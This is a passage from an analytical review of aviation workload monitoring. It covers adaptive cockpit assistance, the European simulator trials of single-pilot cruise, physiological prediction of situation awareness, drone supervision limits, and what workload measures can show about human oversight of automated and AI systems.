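Hamann and Carstengerdes wrote in 2026 that no assistance system in an aircraft yet adapts to pilots' states and needs. *Real-Time Cognitive State Monitoring via Physiological Signals in Commercial Aviation*, a review published in April 2026, likewise found that little of this research had reached operational aviation. Many cars have drowsiness warnings, but these usually rely on how the driver steers, so the same method would be of little use when the autopilot is flying.

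The accuracy that an aircraft system would need depends on what it does with the estimate:

| Type of help | What the software has to establish | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The pilot's state has changed | A distraction |
| Taking over a task | Why it has changed, and which task to take | The pilot loses track of a task or has too little to do |
| Automatic emergency landing | The pilot can no longer fly safely | An unnecessary landing that also disrupts other traffic |

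Hamann and Carstengerdes think that detecting a change in mental demand may be enough for a warning, because the pilot or a colleague can decide how to respond. A measure that can't distinguish workload from fatigue might still be useful for warnings, since either could warrant one. But software that takes over a task needs a measure that distinguishes the two.

The decision to start an automatic landing requires evidence other than a workload reading, because an unconscious pilot and a relaxed one might both have a low reading, and an overloaded pilot may still be flying safely. A series of prompts that the pilot has to answer would be a more direct test of whether anyone is still able to fly, though the software would have to allow for a pilot who is too busy to answer the first one.

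### When the help makes things worse

Software that mistakes fatigue for overload could create a vicious circle. Suppose a tired pilot's brain activity looks like high workload during a quiet cruise, and the software responds by taking over the fuel checks. The pilot now has even less to do and becomes drowsier. The workload estimate rises further, so the software keeps the fuel checks and perhaps takes over the radio too. Engineers designed the loop as negative feedback, but it has become positive feedback because the help increases the signal that triggered it.

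One safeguard is for the software to take over tasks only when something in the flight, such as bad weather or a system failure, could explain an overload. Another is to limit how much work the software can take from the pilot during cruise. A bored pilot may even benefit from getting some work back. In the cruise experiment described earlier, controlling the thrust by hand seemed to keep pilots more alert. But extra work would be a poor remedy for a pilot who needs sleep.

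Sudden changes of control are also dangerous, because the pilot may not know who is flying or what the automation has already done. Software can reduce the surprise by announcing a change a few seconds ahead and letting the pilot refuse it. If the pilot doesn't answer, the designer has to choose between leaving an overloaded pilot without help and taking a task from someone who may not have noticed. If the software takes the task, the display should at least show the change until the pilot acknowledges it. Similarly, the display used by Aricò and colleagues highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio until the air traffic controller moved the pointer over it.

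It also makes sense to start with the mildest help. The software could first point out a neglected task, then simplify the work, and take over only if the pilot still can't cope. Brand and Schulte (2021) built an assistant for military helicopter crews that chooses how to intervene based on the crew's workload and their current and upcoming tasks. They implemented it in a simulator, where the crews also had to direct several uncrewed aircraft. Planning for upcoming tasks could compensate for some of the delay in the workload estimate, since the software could offer help before a busy period begins.

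Hamann and Carstengerdes expect pilots to quickly lose trust in a system that intervenes without good reason, and to stop using it. A more cautious system would raise fewer false alarms, but if it missed most real problems, it would hardly justify installing the sensors. If the system's first intervention is mild, false alarms are less disruptive, so pilots may tolerate more of them.

Pilots might also come to trust the automation too much. A pilot who expects software to step in at busy moments may accept a tighter schedule, or put off asking a colleague for help, and then be unprepared when the sensors fail. Testing this would require the same pilots to use the system for months, but the experiments with students and Army aviators lasted a few sessions at most.

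## Can one pilot fly alone in cruise? The European simulator study

Aircraft manufacturers want to let one airline pilot fly alone in cruise while the other rests. Their case depends partly on workload, because automation already does most of the flying in cruise. In simulator trials for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the lone pilot's workload was mostly acceptable as long as nothing on the aircraft failed, but the researchers could not show that this would be as safe as keeping two pilots on duty.

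### Workload in the minimum-crew rules

The US rule on crew size for large aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1523, requires a crew big enough for safe operation. Manufacturers have to consider each crew member's workload, how easily the crew can reach and use the controls, and the kind of flying the aircraft will do. The European rule, CS 25.1523, has the same requirements. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) lists the six functions that the workload assessment covers: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, running the engines and systems, and making command decisions.

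Appendix D to the US rules adds ten workload factors, including the effort of diagnosing failures, the automation that remains after a failure, and duties that take a crew member away from their post. The last factor is incapacitation. If the operating rules require two pilots, the manufacturer has to consider what happens when one can no longer fly.

A two-pilot airliner should therefore already be manageable for one pilot in an emergency. This does not by itself justify solo cruise, because the second pilot is the reserve for that emergency and would be asleep during solo cruise even on routine flights.

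Neither rule sets a numerical limit on workload. Manufacturers usually compare the new cockpit with one that regulators have already accepted, and calculate how much of the available time the crew's tasks take up. Experienced pilots then fly normal and emergency scenarios in simulators and in the aircraft, and judge whether the workload is acceptable.

A separate European operating rule requires two pilots on every commercial jet and on any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, even if the aircraft passes this assessment with one pilot. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite the number of people on board as one of the main reasons for the rule.

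### What the manufacturers propose

Under a proposal called extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), both pilots would be on duty for take-off and landing, but one could leave the cockpit and sleep during cruise. According to Travel Tomorrow, a news site, Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA for approval of eMCO between 2019 and 2022. Airbus argued that new cockpit technology would let crews organise their time in cruise better. The trade magazine AviTrader names the Airbus A350 as a suitable aircraft, and the Boeing 787 and 777X as possible ones, because they exceed the minimum safety standards.

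Pilots already fly alone for short periods. Under European guidance on "controlled rest", one of two pilots may nap for up to 45 minutes and then has 20 minutes to recover before taking control. The European trials allowed for solo periods of up to 150 minutes.

Airlines now put extra pilots on many long flights so that everyone can rest. eMCO could save money by letting two pilots fly some of those routes, but regulators would have to let a crew of two fly for longer. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, assumed that the limits on flying time would stay the same and therefore expected no economic benefit. That assumption is odd, because the report defines eMCO as a way to extend flight time.

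### Nine crews in an A350 simulator

In the main trial, held in Munich in September 2024, nine crews each flew two scenarios in a full A350 simulator (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025, *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*). The captain always took the rest break while the other pilot flew alone.

The lone pilot could recall the captain by pressing a button. The captain returned to the cockpit within a few minutes, but was not supposed to touch the controls or join in decisions until 15 minutes after the call. The delay simulated recovery from sleep inertia, the grogginess and impaired thinking that follow waking. The captains had actually been awake, waiting in a briefing room or a coffee bar, and both pilots knew that something would cut the rest short.

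After each scenario, the pilots rated their workload on the six NASA-TLX scales, from 0 to 10. They did this once for the solo phase, including the captain's recovery time, and once for the phase when both pilots were back at work. A high performance rating meant success in this trial, whereas it means failure on the standard form. The lone pilots' median performance rating of 9.0 in the first scenario was therefore good, and averaging the six scales without reversing this one would overstate the workload of pilots who felt they had done well.

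Niedermeier and Buch warn that nine crews are too few for any statistical conclusion. The trial could show ways solo cruise might go wrong, but not how often it would.

### A passenger falls ill

The first scenario was a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, passing Portugal. Ten minutes into the solo phase, the cabin crew reported that a passenger felt dizzy. At 20 minutes the passenger was unconscious. At 30 minutes the passenger had regained consciousness and a doctor on board was satisfied, but at 35 minutes the doctor asked for a landing as soon as possible. Meanwhile, the weather at Lisbon, the obvious place to land, was getting worse, and the airport eventually closed.

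The procedures did not specify when to recall the captain. Four pilots recalled the captain early, two after the first call and two after the second. The other five waited for the final call, when a diversion was unavoidable. Some of these five said their priority was to reach the destination and not give up at the first sign of a medical problem.

The lone pilots' median rating for mental demand was 3.0 out of 10, but ratings ranged from 1 to 8.5. The table gives their ratings for both phases and for the solo phase of the second scenario, a hydraulic failure. One crew cancelled, so there is no Crew 6.

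| Crew | Captain recalled after | Medical case, alone | Medical case, both pilots | Hydraulic case, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First call | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | First call | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | Second call | 8.5 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| 10 | Second call | 3 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 3 | Final call | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | Final call | 4.2 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 5 | Final call | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 | Final call | 5.2 | 3.7 | 7.9 |
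| 9 | Final call | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The median of 3.0 makes the solo phase look easier than it was. In Crews 1, 2 and 10, the captain was back on duty before the final call, so those three ratings don't cover the emergency. The median for the other six pilots is 4.7, which is still moderate.

Zon and Roelen report that pilots who recalled the captain early had a lower workload. That was true of three of the four while they were alone, but in Crews 1 and 2 mental demand rose to 8 and 5 after the captain returned. Early recall seems to have moved the hard part of the flight to a time when two people could share it. That is a good reason to recall the captain early, though it doesn't make the flight less demanding.

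Crew 7 is the exception in the early group. They chose Porto Santo, a small island airport nearby, and had to descend steeply to reach it. They sent a message asking about medical care there but never checked for a reply. Much of their workload came from their choice of airport, which no calculation of task demand made before the flight would have included.

The simulator also left out the pressure that might keep a lone pilot from pressing the button. On a real flight, waking the captain could use up rest the crew needs later, and in the worst case the aircraft might not reach its destination within the legal flying time. Several first officers said it would be even harder to wake a captain for what might turn out to be nothing.

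### How Crew 5 chose a closed airport

Before the captain was back on duty, the lone pilot in Crew 5 decided to divert to Lisbon, having overlooked the notice that the airport was closed. His workload ratings were moderate: 6 for mental demand, 5 for time pressure, 5 for effort and 1 for frustration. An alarm set at 7 out of 10 for mental demand would have gone off for Crew 7 but not for Crew 5.

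His rating of situation awareness was much more revealing. The trial used the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which has ten questions, each answered from 0 to 10. Three concern the demands of the situation, four the attention and capacity the pilot had available (the "supply"), and three how well the pilot understood what was going on. The score is

situation awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

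If a pilot's answers add up to 21 for understanding, 15 for demand and 28 for supply, the score is 21 − (15 − 28), or 34. Niedermeier and Buch write that they used the median answer in each group, but medians cannot give a score above 20, and most of the scores they report are far higher. They must have added the answers instead, so the highest possible score is 70.

The lone pilots' median score in the medical case was 39.0. The pilot in Crew 5 scored 20.0, the lowest of the nine, and 14.1 for the second phase. He appears to have filled in the questionnaire after the flight, when he already knew about the closed airport, so his low scores don't show that a situation-awareness rating can detect a mistake that a workload rating misses. During the flight, a pilot who believes that Lisbon is open has no reason to rate his understanding as poor.

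The formula also lowers the score when demand rises, even if understanding stays the same. In the example, raising demand from 15 to 24 reduces the score from 34 to 25. The returning captains rated their situation awareness higher than the lone pilots did, with medians of 49.6 and 39.0 in the medical case. Niedermeier and Buch take this as a sign that the captains caught up quickly. They may have, but a captain who is only watching also faces less demand, so the formula subtracts less from the score.

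The captain of Crew 5 didn't catch the mistake straight away either, and at first asked air traffic control for directions to Lisbon. The two pilots discovered it when they went through the decision together, and they diverted to Faro instead. In Crew 1, the captain chose Lisbon after returning, having missed the same notice. The trial's staff had given the notice to the lone pilot while the captain was away. Both cases suggest that part of the danger in solo cruise comes from the handover, when the captain has the authority to decide but only the lone pilot has the information.

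### Two hydraulic failures

In the second scenario, the crews were flying from Munich to San Francisco and had just reached the North Atlantic. Ten minutes into the solo phase, one hydraulic system overheated and the pilot had to switch off its pumps. All nine pilots recalled the captain within a few minutes, as the checklist required for this kind of warning. As the captain sat down, the second hydraulic system began to lose fluid. The aircraft then depended on its electrical backup, although the autopilot still worked.

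The lone pilots' median rating for mental demand was 7.9, compared with 3.0 in the medical case. Four of the nine rated it 8 or higher, including two who gave the maximum of 10. Two others gave it 0. One of them, the pilot in Crew 9, rated nearly everything close to zero in both scenarios. His captain rated the second phase of the same double hydraulic failure at 6.9. We can't tell from the rating alone whether the Crew 9 pilot found the failure effortless or used the scale differently from everyone else.

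The ratings probably understate what the job would demand of somebody who was really alone, because the captain started helping before the 15 minutes were up in six of the nine hydraulic runs and five of the nine medical runs. Some captains calculated the landing distance and others joined in the decision. Many pilots found it artificial to make a captain sit and watch an emergency. Anyone who relies on the waiting period in a safety case would have to assume that captains will respect it, which most of these did not.

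All the lone pilots switched off the correct pumps. One accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first failure and noticed only because another warning sounded. He blamed the mistake on high workload. Three crews left reverse thrust out of their landing calculations, although it still worked. This ruled out every airport nearer than London, which was about an hour further away, even though the aircraft was displaying a red message to land as soon as possible. Solo flying did not obviously cause that decision, since both pilots were in the cockpit when the crews chose where to land.

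Across the two scenarios, the lone pilot chose a diversion without waiting for the captain in 8 of 18 flights, and the crew later changed the choice in 4 of those 8. But waiting also had a drawback for Crew 8, whose lone pilot kept flying towards Iceland while the captain recovered, taking the aircraft further from the British airports.

The pilots said the A350 made the failure manageable. Its screens led them through the checklist and summarised the damage for the returning captain. Several said the same failure would have been much harder on an A320, A330 or A340, so the results shouldn't be applied to older aircraft.

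### Sleep, boredom and an engine fire

Nobody slept in the A350 trial. A smaller trial in an A320 simulator in Braunschweig, reported by Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, studied sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. The researchers planned to test ten crews twice each, but after ten months of recruiting they had only five crews, who each came once. The pilots received no fee, and the subject was politically sensitive.

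The pilots arrived at three in the morning after about three and a half hours of sleep. At 6:30 the first officer settled down to sleep in the cockpit seat and the captain flew alone. Two crews completed the full solo period of two and a half hours. For the other three, air traffic control announced after 67 minutes that the destination had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. Three minutes later an engine caught fire. The first two crews had the same fire 40 minutes after the solo period ended.

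Ninety minutes into the solo period, the two captains who flew all of it both rated their workload at 1 out of 5, the lowest possible. Their sleepiness averaged 8.5 out of 9 and their boredom 6 out of 7. Across all five crews, four captains reported high fatigue while alone, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. According to one sentence in the report's conclusion, workload rose during the solo period, but the ratings and the report's summary show that it was lower.

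The conditions were harsh because the captains had no coffee or food, and they kept still and called the cabin less than usual to avoid waking their colleague. The study also had no comparison group with two pilots awake, so the early start and long morning, rather than flying alone, might have made the captains sleepy. Even so, a regulator looking only at the workload ratings would not have seen a problem.

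Sleep inertia seemed to have little effect on how quickly crews pushed the fire button. In the two interrupted crews with usable sleep recordings, the first officers had slept for an average of 38 minutes and had been awake for about 4 minutes when the fire started. On average, the interrupted crews pushed the button after 1.0 minutes and the others after 0.9. The interrupted crews took longer to clear the final warning, which isn't urgent. They averaged 6.1 minutes against 2.3, mainly because one crew needed 11 minutes.

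One of the three first officers who were woken felt unfit to act, so his captain did both jobs. Another captain slowed down to give his colleague time to wake up. The response times might not reflect either problem. All the first officers with recordings had woken from light sleep, and waking from deep sleep in the middle of the night would probably be worse.

### Why acceptable workload was not enough

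Zon and Roelen summarized the project in June 2025 and concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". Their biggest concerns were about losing what a second pilot does simply by being there and awake, rather than about workload.

One is noticing that a colleague is no longer fit to fly. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to detect a colleague's subtle incapacitation, and Zon and Roelen set this as the standard for any replacement. They found no instrument that met it. Software could check for illogical control inputs, but in cruise a pilot may make none for long periods. A cabin crew member could look in every 15 minutes, but that would be too late for many problems and impossible on a cargo flight. They also ruled out electrodes for brain and heart recordings because they thought pilots wouldn't accept them.

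Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite US accident data from 1980 to 1989. A pilot became incapacitated on 51 scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot landed safely every time. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all of them on flights with a single pilot. The two groups involved different aircraft and different kinds of flight, and eMCO would have a second pilot on board, but someone or something would have to wake that pilot.

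Drowsiness is a milder and more common form of the same problem. In a survey for the project, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. This figure is rough, because the survey didn't define the term and the reports apparently include severe tiredness. But it suggests that pilots fairly often fly with someone who isn't fully fit, and in solo cruise no second pilot would be there to notice.

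The lone pilot also loses the cross-check, in which one pilot confirms what the other has decided or is about to do. Aircraft systems could check some predictable actions, such as switching off the right pump. They are less likely to flag a plausible decision, such as diverting to Lisbon, unless designers have foreseen that mistake. Zon and Roelen found no technology or procedure that made up for the loss of the cross-check.

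Some emergencies leave a sleeping pilot no time to wake up properly. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act sensibly. The pilot would have to wake up, understand the situation and put on an oxygen mask in that time.

Toilet breaks are also a problem. The lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours, but healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet visits on average. A pilot who couldn't wait would have to hand over to a colleague who might still be drowsy from sleep.

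The researchers based their conclusion on today's cockpits, so it does not establish that solo cruise is dangerous in itself. The manufacturers had not given them details of the systems they are developing, and a good incapacitation detector or automatic cross-check might change the answer. But the manufacturers were responsible for showing that their systems could replace the second pilot, and the researchers could not assume this without knowing what the systems did.

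### The dispute over reduced crews

Pilot unions oppose leaving one pilot alone in cruise, even with better technology. Tim Perry, president of the Canadian branch of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), told AviTrader that having two pilots on the flight deck is safest. ALPA's *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025) argues that common medical conditions can make a pilot urgently need the toilet, which might force a lone pilot to declare an incapacitation.

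In *Aeromedical concerns about extended minimum crew operations*, Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) object to using evidence from today's long-haul flights to predict how alert a lone pilot would be. Their objection is strong because an extra pilot on those flights can rest while two others stay on duty. The flights therefore provide little evidence about boredom when a pilot is alone in the cockpit, or about waking up to an emergency with only one colleague.

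Unions want to protect jobs and manufacturers want to sell aircraft, but those interests don't make their arguments wrong. According to *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025), the subject became so sensitive that EASA asked the project to stop promoting its website and kept the project out of public conferences. The project still consulted Airbus, Dassault, Embraer and international pilots' associations.

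EASA accepted the finding and now wants manufacturers to first develop a "smart cockpit" that would reduce workload and monitor the crew's performance and alertness. The system would have to prove effective on flights with two pilots. This order is sensible because an incapacitation detector that misses a drowsy pilot on such a flight does little harm, and the other pilot can help establish what it missed.

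In January 2025, EASA therefore moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). EASA could still decide against them.

In September 2026, US regulators withdrew exemptions that had allowed one pilot to fly older Citation business jets that normally require two. The decision has limited bearing on eMCO, because those flights had no second pilot on board to wake. Regulators also haven't rejected single-pilot jets in general. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck list the Citation 525, a light jet from the same family, among those approved for one pilot, provided the cockpit keeps the equipment and layout that regulators assessed.

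## When a workload estimate can show that oversight still works

Oversight is effective when the supervisor can notice a failure, understand it, decide what to do and act in time. A workload estimate gives some information about each of these abilities, but it is better at showing that a supervisor is in trouble than that they are ready. In the European trials, acceptable workload was not enough to show that solo cruise was safe.

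### Noticing, understanding, deciding and acting

Suppose a fuel leak starts in cruise while the autopilot is flying, and the nearest suitable airport will be out of reach in 20 minutes. The pilot takes 9 minutes to notice that the fuel is below plan, 6 to work out that the cause is a leak and not a faulty gauge, 4 to choose an airport and 2 to set the new course. The total is 21 minutes, so the pilot is a minute too late to reach the airport, although no single step went badly wrong.

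High workload is a useful warning sign because a pilot with no mental capacity left may not notice the fuel figures at all. Low workload offers little reassurance, because the pilot may have last checked the fuel a minute ago or an hour ago. An eye tracker would be a better way to find out when the pilot last looked.

A pilot's understanding is harder to infer from a workload estimate. A pilot who wrongly concludes that the gauge is faulty may relax, so the estimate would fall while the danger grows. The pilot in Crew 5 reported a moderate workload while planning to land at a closed airport.

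A workload estimate can help explain why people accept whatever an automated system suggests. They may trust it, or they may be too busy to check. *Operator-agnostic and real-time usable psychophysiological models of trust, workload, and situation awareness* (2025), a study of people supervising a simulated life-support system, gives this as a reason to measure trust and workload separately. If the workload estimate is high, lack of time is the more likely explanation.

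However, no workload figure can reveal whether a first officer feels entitled to overrule the machine, or the captain.

Workload measures are most useful for judging whether a person can act in time. The ratio of time required to time available measures this directly, and designers can estimate it before anyone flies. But spare capacity doesn't help if the automation can do serious damage in 2 seconds and a person needs 10 seconds to take over.

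### High or low workload, good or poor awareness

Workload and situation awareness can combine in four ways:

| | Good situation awareness | Poor situation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| **Low workload** | A calm pilot who is following the flight | A pilot who has lost track of the automation without realising it |
| **High workload** | A pilot who knows what is wrong but has too much to do | A pilot struggling with a failure they don't understand |

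An alarm for high workload would miss a pilot who has quietly lost track of the flight. Setting the alarm for low workload instead would catch that pilot, but it would also go off for every calm pilot who is following the flight.

The two overloaded pilots need different help. Taking over the radio would probably be enough for the pilot who knows what is wrong. The other needs a clear explanation of the failure, and automatically reassigning tasks could add to the confusion.

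High workload probably makes poor awareness more likely, because keeping track of a flight takes mental capacity, but it may still not be a good way to find poor awareness. For example, on a 600-minute flight with 12 minutes of high workload, a pilot might have poor awareness for 30% of the busy minutes and 5% of the others. Poor awareness is then six times as likely in a busy minute, but the busy minutes contain fewer than 4 of the 33 minutes of poor awareness. The other 29 or so occur when workload is low, because there are so many more quiet minutes.

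### Predicting awareness from the body

Researchers can test situation awareness by freezing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking questions, but they can't do this in flight. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) investigated whether physiological recordings could replace the questions.

The 31 participants, seven of whom had flown aircraft, worked for 24 minutes on a modified version of NASA's task battery. An autopilot handled the tracking task and sometimes failed. Participants wore EEG and fNIRS sensors, eye-tracking glasses, and sensors for heart activity, breathing and skin conductance.

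The simulation froze 12 times. Each time, participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six on each level of awareness. A perception question might be whether a pump was on, a comprehension question whether a tank was filling, and a projection question whether the tank would pass its limit within 30 seconds.

The researchers scored their models with Q², which compares a model's errors on unseen data with the errors from always guessing the average. A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0.

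| Model | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sensors in one model | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| One model per sensor, combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| EEG and eye tracking only, combined | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

The signals contain information about awareness. Smith and colleagues shuffled the scores and retrained the six-sensor models 50 times, and the models trained on shuffled scores always did worse than the originals. But they accept that the predictions may not yet be good enough to use in real operations.

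The test was also easier than a real cockpit would be, because every participant's data appeared in both the training and test sets. Each score was an average over three successive freezes, and neighbouring scores shared two of the three. A model could therefore train on part of the answer it later had to predict. Because of the averaging, each score also covers about six minutes, which is too long to identify the moment when someone lost track.

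The same team tested the harder case in *Generalizing Predictive Models of Situation Awareness to Unseen Participants* (2025). The table gives the average error in standard deviations, so lower is better.

| Level of awareness | Person included in training | New person |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.74 | 1.01 |
| Comprehension | 0.76 | 1.06 |
| Projection | 0.69 | 0.92 |

If scores follow a bell curve, always guessing the average gives an error of about 0.8. On new people, the models apparently did worse than this guess, which uses no sensor data. Adding background information about each person reduced the errors, but Smith and colleagues conclude that monitoring someone's awareness still depends on training data from that person.

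In *Multimodal approach to situation awareness classification using physiological sensors*, Shen, Clark and colleagues (2026) used data from the same 31 people for a simpler task, classifying awareness as high or low. Their models beat simple guessing strategies except on projection, where they were not significantly better than always giving the same answer. Projection was the easiest of the three levels to predict in the 2025 study, so the level the sensors capture best seems to depend on the analysis.

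### People supervising an autonomous system

The life-support study had more encouraging results on new people. Ten participants supervised a simulated spacecraft system that recommended a response to each fault. They completed 15 trials of 50 to 95 seconds, and the recommendations were wrong in four of them. The system's authority varied from offering three possible actions to acting by itself unless the person refused.

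In *Operator-agnostic and real-time usable psychophysiological models of trust, workload, and situation awareness*, participants rated their trust, workload and situation awareness after each trial. The researchers built models to predict these ratings from heart activity, breathing, skin conductance and eye recordings. For people whose data were not used to train the models, Q² was 0.58 for trust, 0.46 for workload and 0.74 for situation awareness.

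The 0.74 is hard to compare with the results from Smith and colleagues because it measures how well a model predicted people's ratings of their own situation awareness, which can be high even when they have missed a fault. The ratings came from SART, which gives a lower score when demand is higher, so a model could do well partly by detecting demand. Ten people are also very few for a claim about people in general.

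On three occasions, a participant gave the highest workload rating after a trial in which the system was unreliable. The researchers removed these trials from the workload data because the faulty system, rather than extreme workload, seemed to have made the task impossible. That makes sense for a study of workload, but human oversight is meant for cases where the system is faulty, and a monitor trained without such cases may handle them badly.

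Aviation's methods for measuring workload apply well to the supervision of AI systems, as do its warnings about unnoticed disengagement and differences between people. Its thresholds don't apply, because a pilot can compare an altitude with the one the controller assigned, whereas somebody reviewing an AI system's recommendation may have no such reference.

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes FOR-DEC AI, a system that helps crews compare options during a flight. Its developer says the pilot remains the decision-maker. A pilot who accepts the system's preferred option within two seconds may have a low workload because the answer was obvious, or because they didn't check it. Giving crews some wrong recommendations in a simulator and counting how many they reject would test oversight much better than measuring their workload.

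### False alarms on a quiet flight

Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms if overload is rare. If the pilot is overloaded for 12 minutes of the earlier 600-minute flight, a monitor that catches 90% of those minutes and wrongly flags 10% of the other 588 will flag about 11 minutes correctly and 59 wrongly.

true alarms = 0.90 × 12 = 10.8 minutes

false alarms = 0.10 × 588 = 58.8 minutes

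share of flagged minutes that are real = 10.8 ÷ (10.8 + 58.8) = 16%

If the monitor wrongly flags only 1% of normal minutes, false alarms fall to 5.9 minutes and the share of alarms that are real rises to 65%.

Laboratory tests hide this problem because they usually include a lot of hard work. In a two-hour experiment in which the pilot is overloaded half the time, the original monitor, with the same error rates, would flag 54 minutes correctly and 6 wrongly, so 90% of its alarms would be real.

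Current models would do far worse on a new pilot. Xu and colleagues' best workload model labelled 60% of manoeuvres correctly for new pilots in real aircraft. A monitor that was right 60% of the time on both overloaded and normal minutes would flag about 7 minutes correctly and 235 wrongly, so only 3% of the minutes it flagged would be overloaded. On the many flights with no overload, every alarm would be false.

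Whether pilots would tolerate a warning depends partly on how its false minutes are spread. Fifty-nine separate false alerts would be intolerable, but a single hour-long one might annoy the pilot only once. Waiting for several flagged minutes in a row before alerting would remove isolated errors, but not errors caused by fatigue, which can keep a reading high for hours. At the 1% rate, a discreet light might be acceptable, since it would come on wrongly for only six minutes in ten hours.

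Taking over from a pilot requires stronger evidence. Even at the 1% rate, software that took over in every flagged minute would be taking work from a pilot who didn't need help in about a third of them.

Combining the estimate with flight data could greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the software acts on a flagged minute only if there is also a system failure or severe weather, and that one of these is present in all 12 overloaded minutes and 30 of the others. With the original monitor, the software would then act on 3 false flags instead of 59, and 78% of the flags it acted on would be correct. This assumes that the monitor's error rate stays at 10% in bad weather, when a pilot who is coping well may still have a racing heart.

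### One supervisor, several drones

A person who supervises several drones divides their attention between them. Researchers who study human–robot interaction estimate how many one person can handle with a figure called fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a drone can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the supervisor then needs to attend to it. Together they give the fan-out, the number of drones one supervisor can handle. If a drone can fly alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, the fan-out is 9 ÷ 1 + 1, or 10, because nine drones can fly alone while the supervisor attends to the tenth.

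The formula assumes that the drones are identical and never need help at the same time. It also assumes that the supervisor switches between them instantly and has no other duties. If the supervisor needs an extra 30 seconds to remember what each drone was doing, interaction time rises to 1.5 minutes and fan-out falls to 7. Later versions add the time drones spend waiting for attention.

A supervisor working at the full fan-out is busy all the time and has no time left for an emergency. In a 2007 experiment by Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, people redirected simulated missiles in flight. They did about as well with 12 missiles as with 8, but worse with 16, and their performance suffered when they were busy more than about 70% of the time. With a 70% limit, the supervisor in the example should have 7 drones instead of 10, or about 5 if switching takes 30 seconds.

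The 70% figure is a reasonable starting point for planning, but it comes from particular tasks, and measures of busy time usually leave out the effort of watching. It is also an average. If one of 7 drones has a failure that takes 5 minutes to fix, about three of the others will need attention in the meantime.

Neglect time, which is how long a drone normally performs well without attention, is the least reliable part of the calculation for judging oversight. If a drone fails without an alert just after the supervisor looks away, the failure could go unnoticed for 9 minutes, and the supervisor's workload would stay the same throughout.

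### Design limits, staffing and live alerts

The evidence best supports using workload measures at the design stage, when manufacturers can average over many people. In the DLR cockpit trial, the change in heart rate from the easiest to the hardest level varied between pilots with a standard deviation of about 9 beats per minute. The average over 36 such pilots would have a standard error of 9 ÷ √36, or about 1.5 beats per minute. A live monitor assesses one pilot, so it can't average out these differences. Designers can also stage failures and check whether people catch them, then set limits with a safety margin.

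Planning staff numbers and breaks is the next most promising use. An employer can test in a simulator how many drones a person can supervise, or how long they can watch before they start missing faults, without monitoring anybody at work. The plan will be wrong for some people on some days, so it needs a margin and a way for staff to ask for relief. Live alerts have the least support, because they must be accurate for one person at one moment, often in conditions the model was not trained on.

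Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks*, propose developing live monitors in four phases:

1. **A computer game.** Volunteers are cheap to recruit and need little training, but the game may have little in common with the job.
2. **A partial simulator.** This reproduces the core of the task.
3. **A full simulator.** This is realistic but expensive.
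4. **Real work.** This is the final check, and it can disrupt the job or require certification.

Developers would drop sensors that prove irrelevant or redundant, so professionals would get a lighter and more reliable system. One of the researchers has worked as a tower controller, and the paper uses air traffic control to show why outcomes need careful scoring. A session without a collision isn't necessarily a success, because the controller may have let aircraft get too close or given a clearance that would be dangerous if the radio failed.

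The plan is sensible but untested, and more realism alone won't show whether a monitor works. A sensor that adds nothing in an exciting game might be the only one that detects boredom on a night shift. Each phase should therefore include long quiet periods and people who were not in the training data, and its results should include false alarms per hour.

A workload estimate is evidence that oversight still works only if it has been tested against how often supervisors miss failures. Suppose supervisors catch 95% of planted faults when their workload estimate is between 20 and 60, 75% when it is higher and 70% when it is lower. An estimate of 40 would then be evidence that oversight is working, for that job and that kind of fault.

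### What European rules ask of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use. As appropriate to the system, a supervisor must be able to understand its abilities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Under the article, supervisors should also remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. These requirements closely match noticing, understanding, deciding and acting, but the article sets no limit on workload.

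The Act applies Article 14 only indirectly to AI built into aircraft. Its Article 108 changes the EU's main aviation safety law so that future aviation rules on AI safety components must take Article 14's requirements into account, which leaves the details to aviation regulators.

In late 2025, the European Commission said that most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 or August 2027, and proposed postponing them. EASA's timetable matters more for cockpit systems. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and took public comments until March 2026. Ryan reports that it had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

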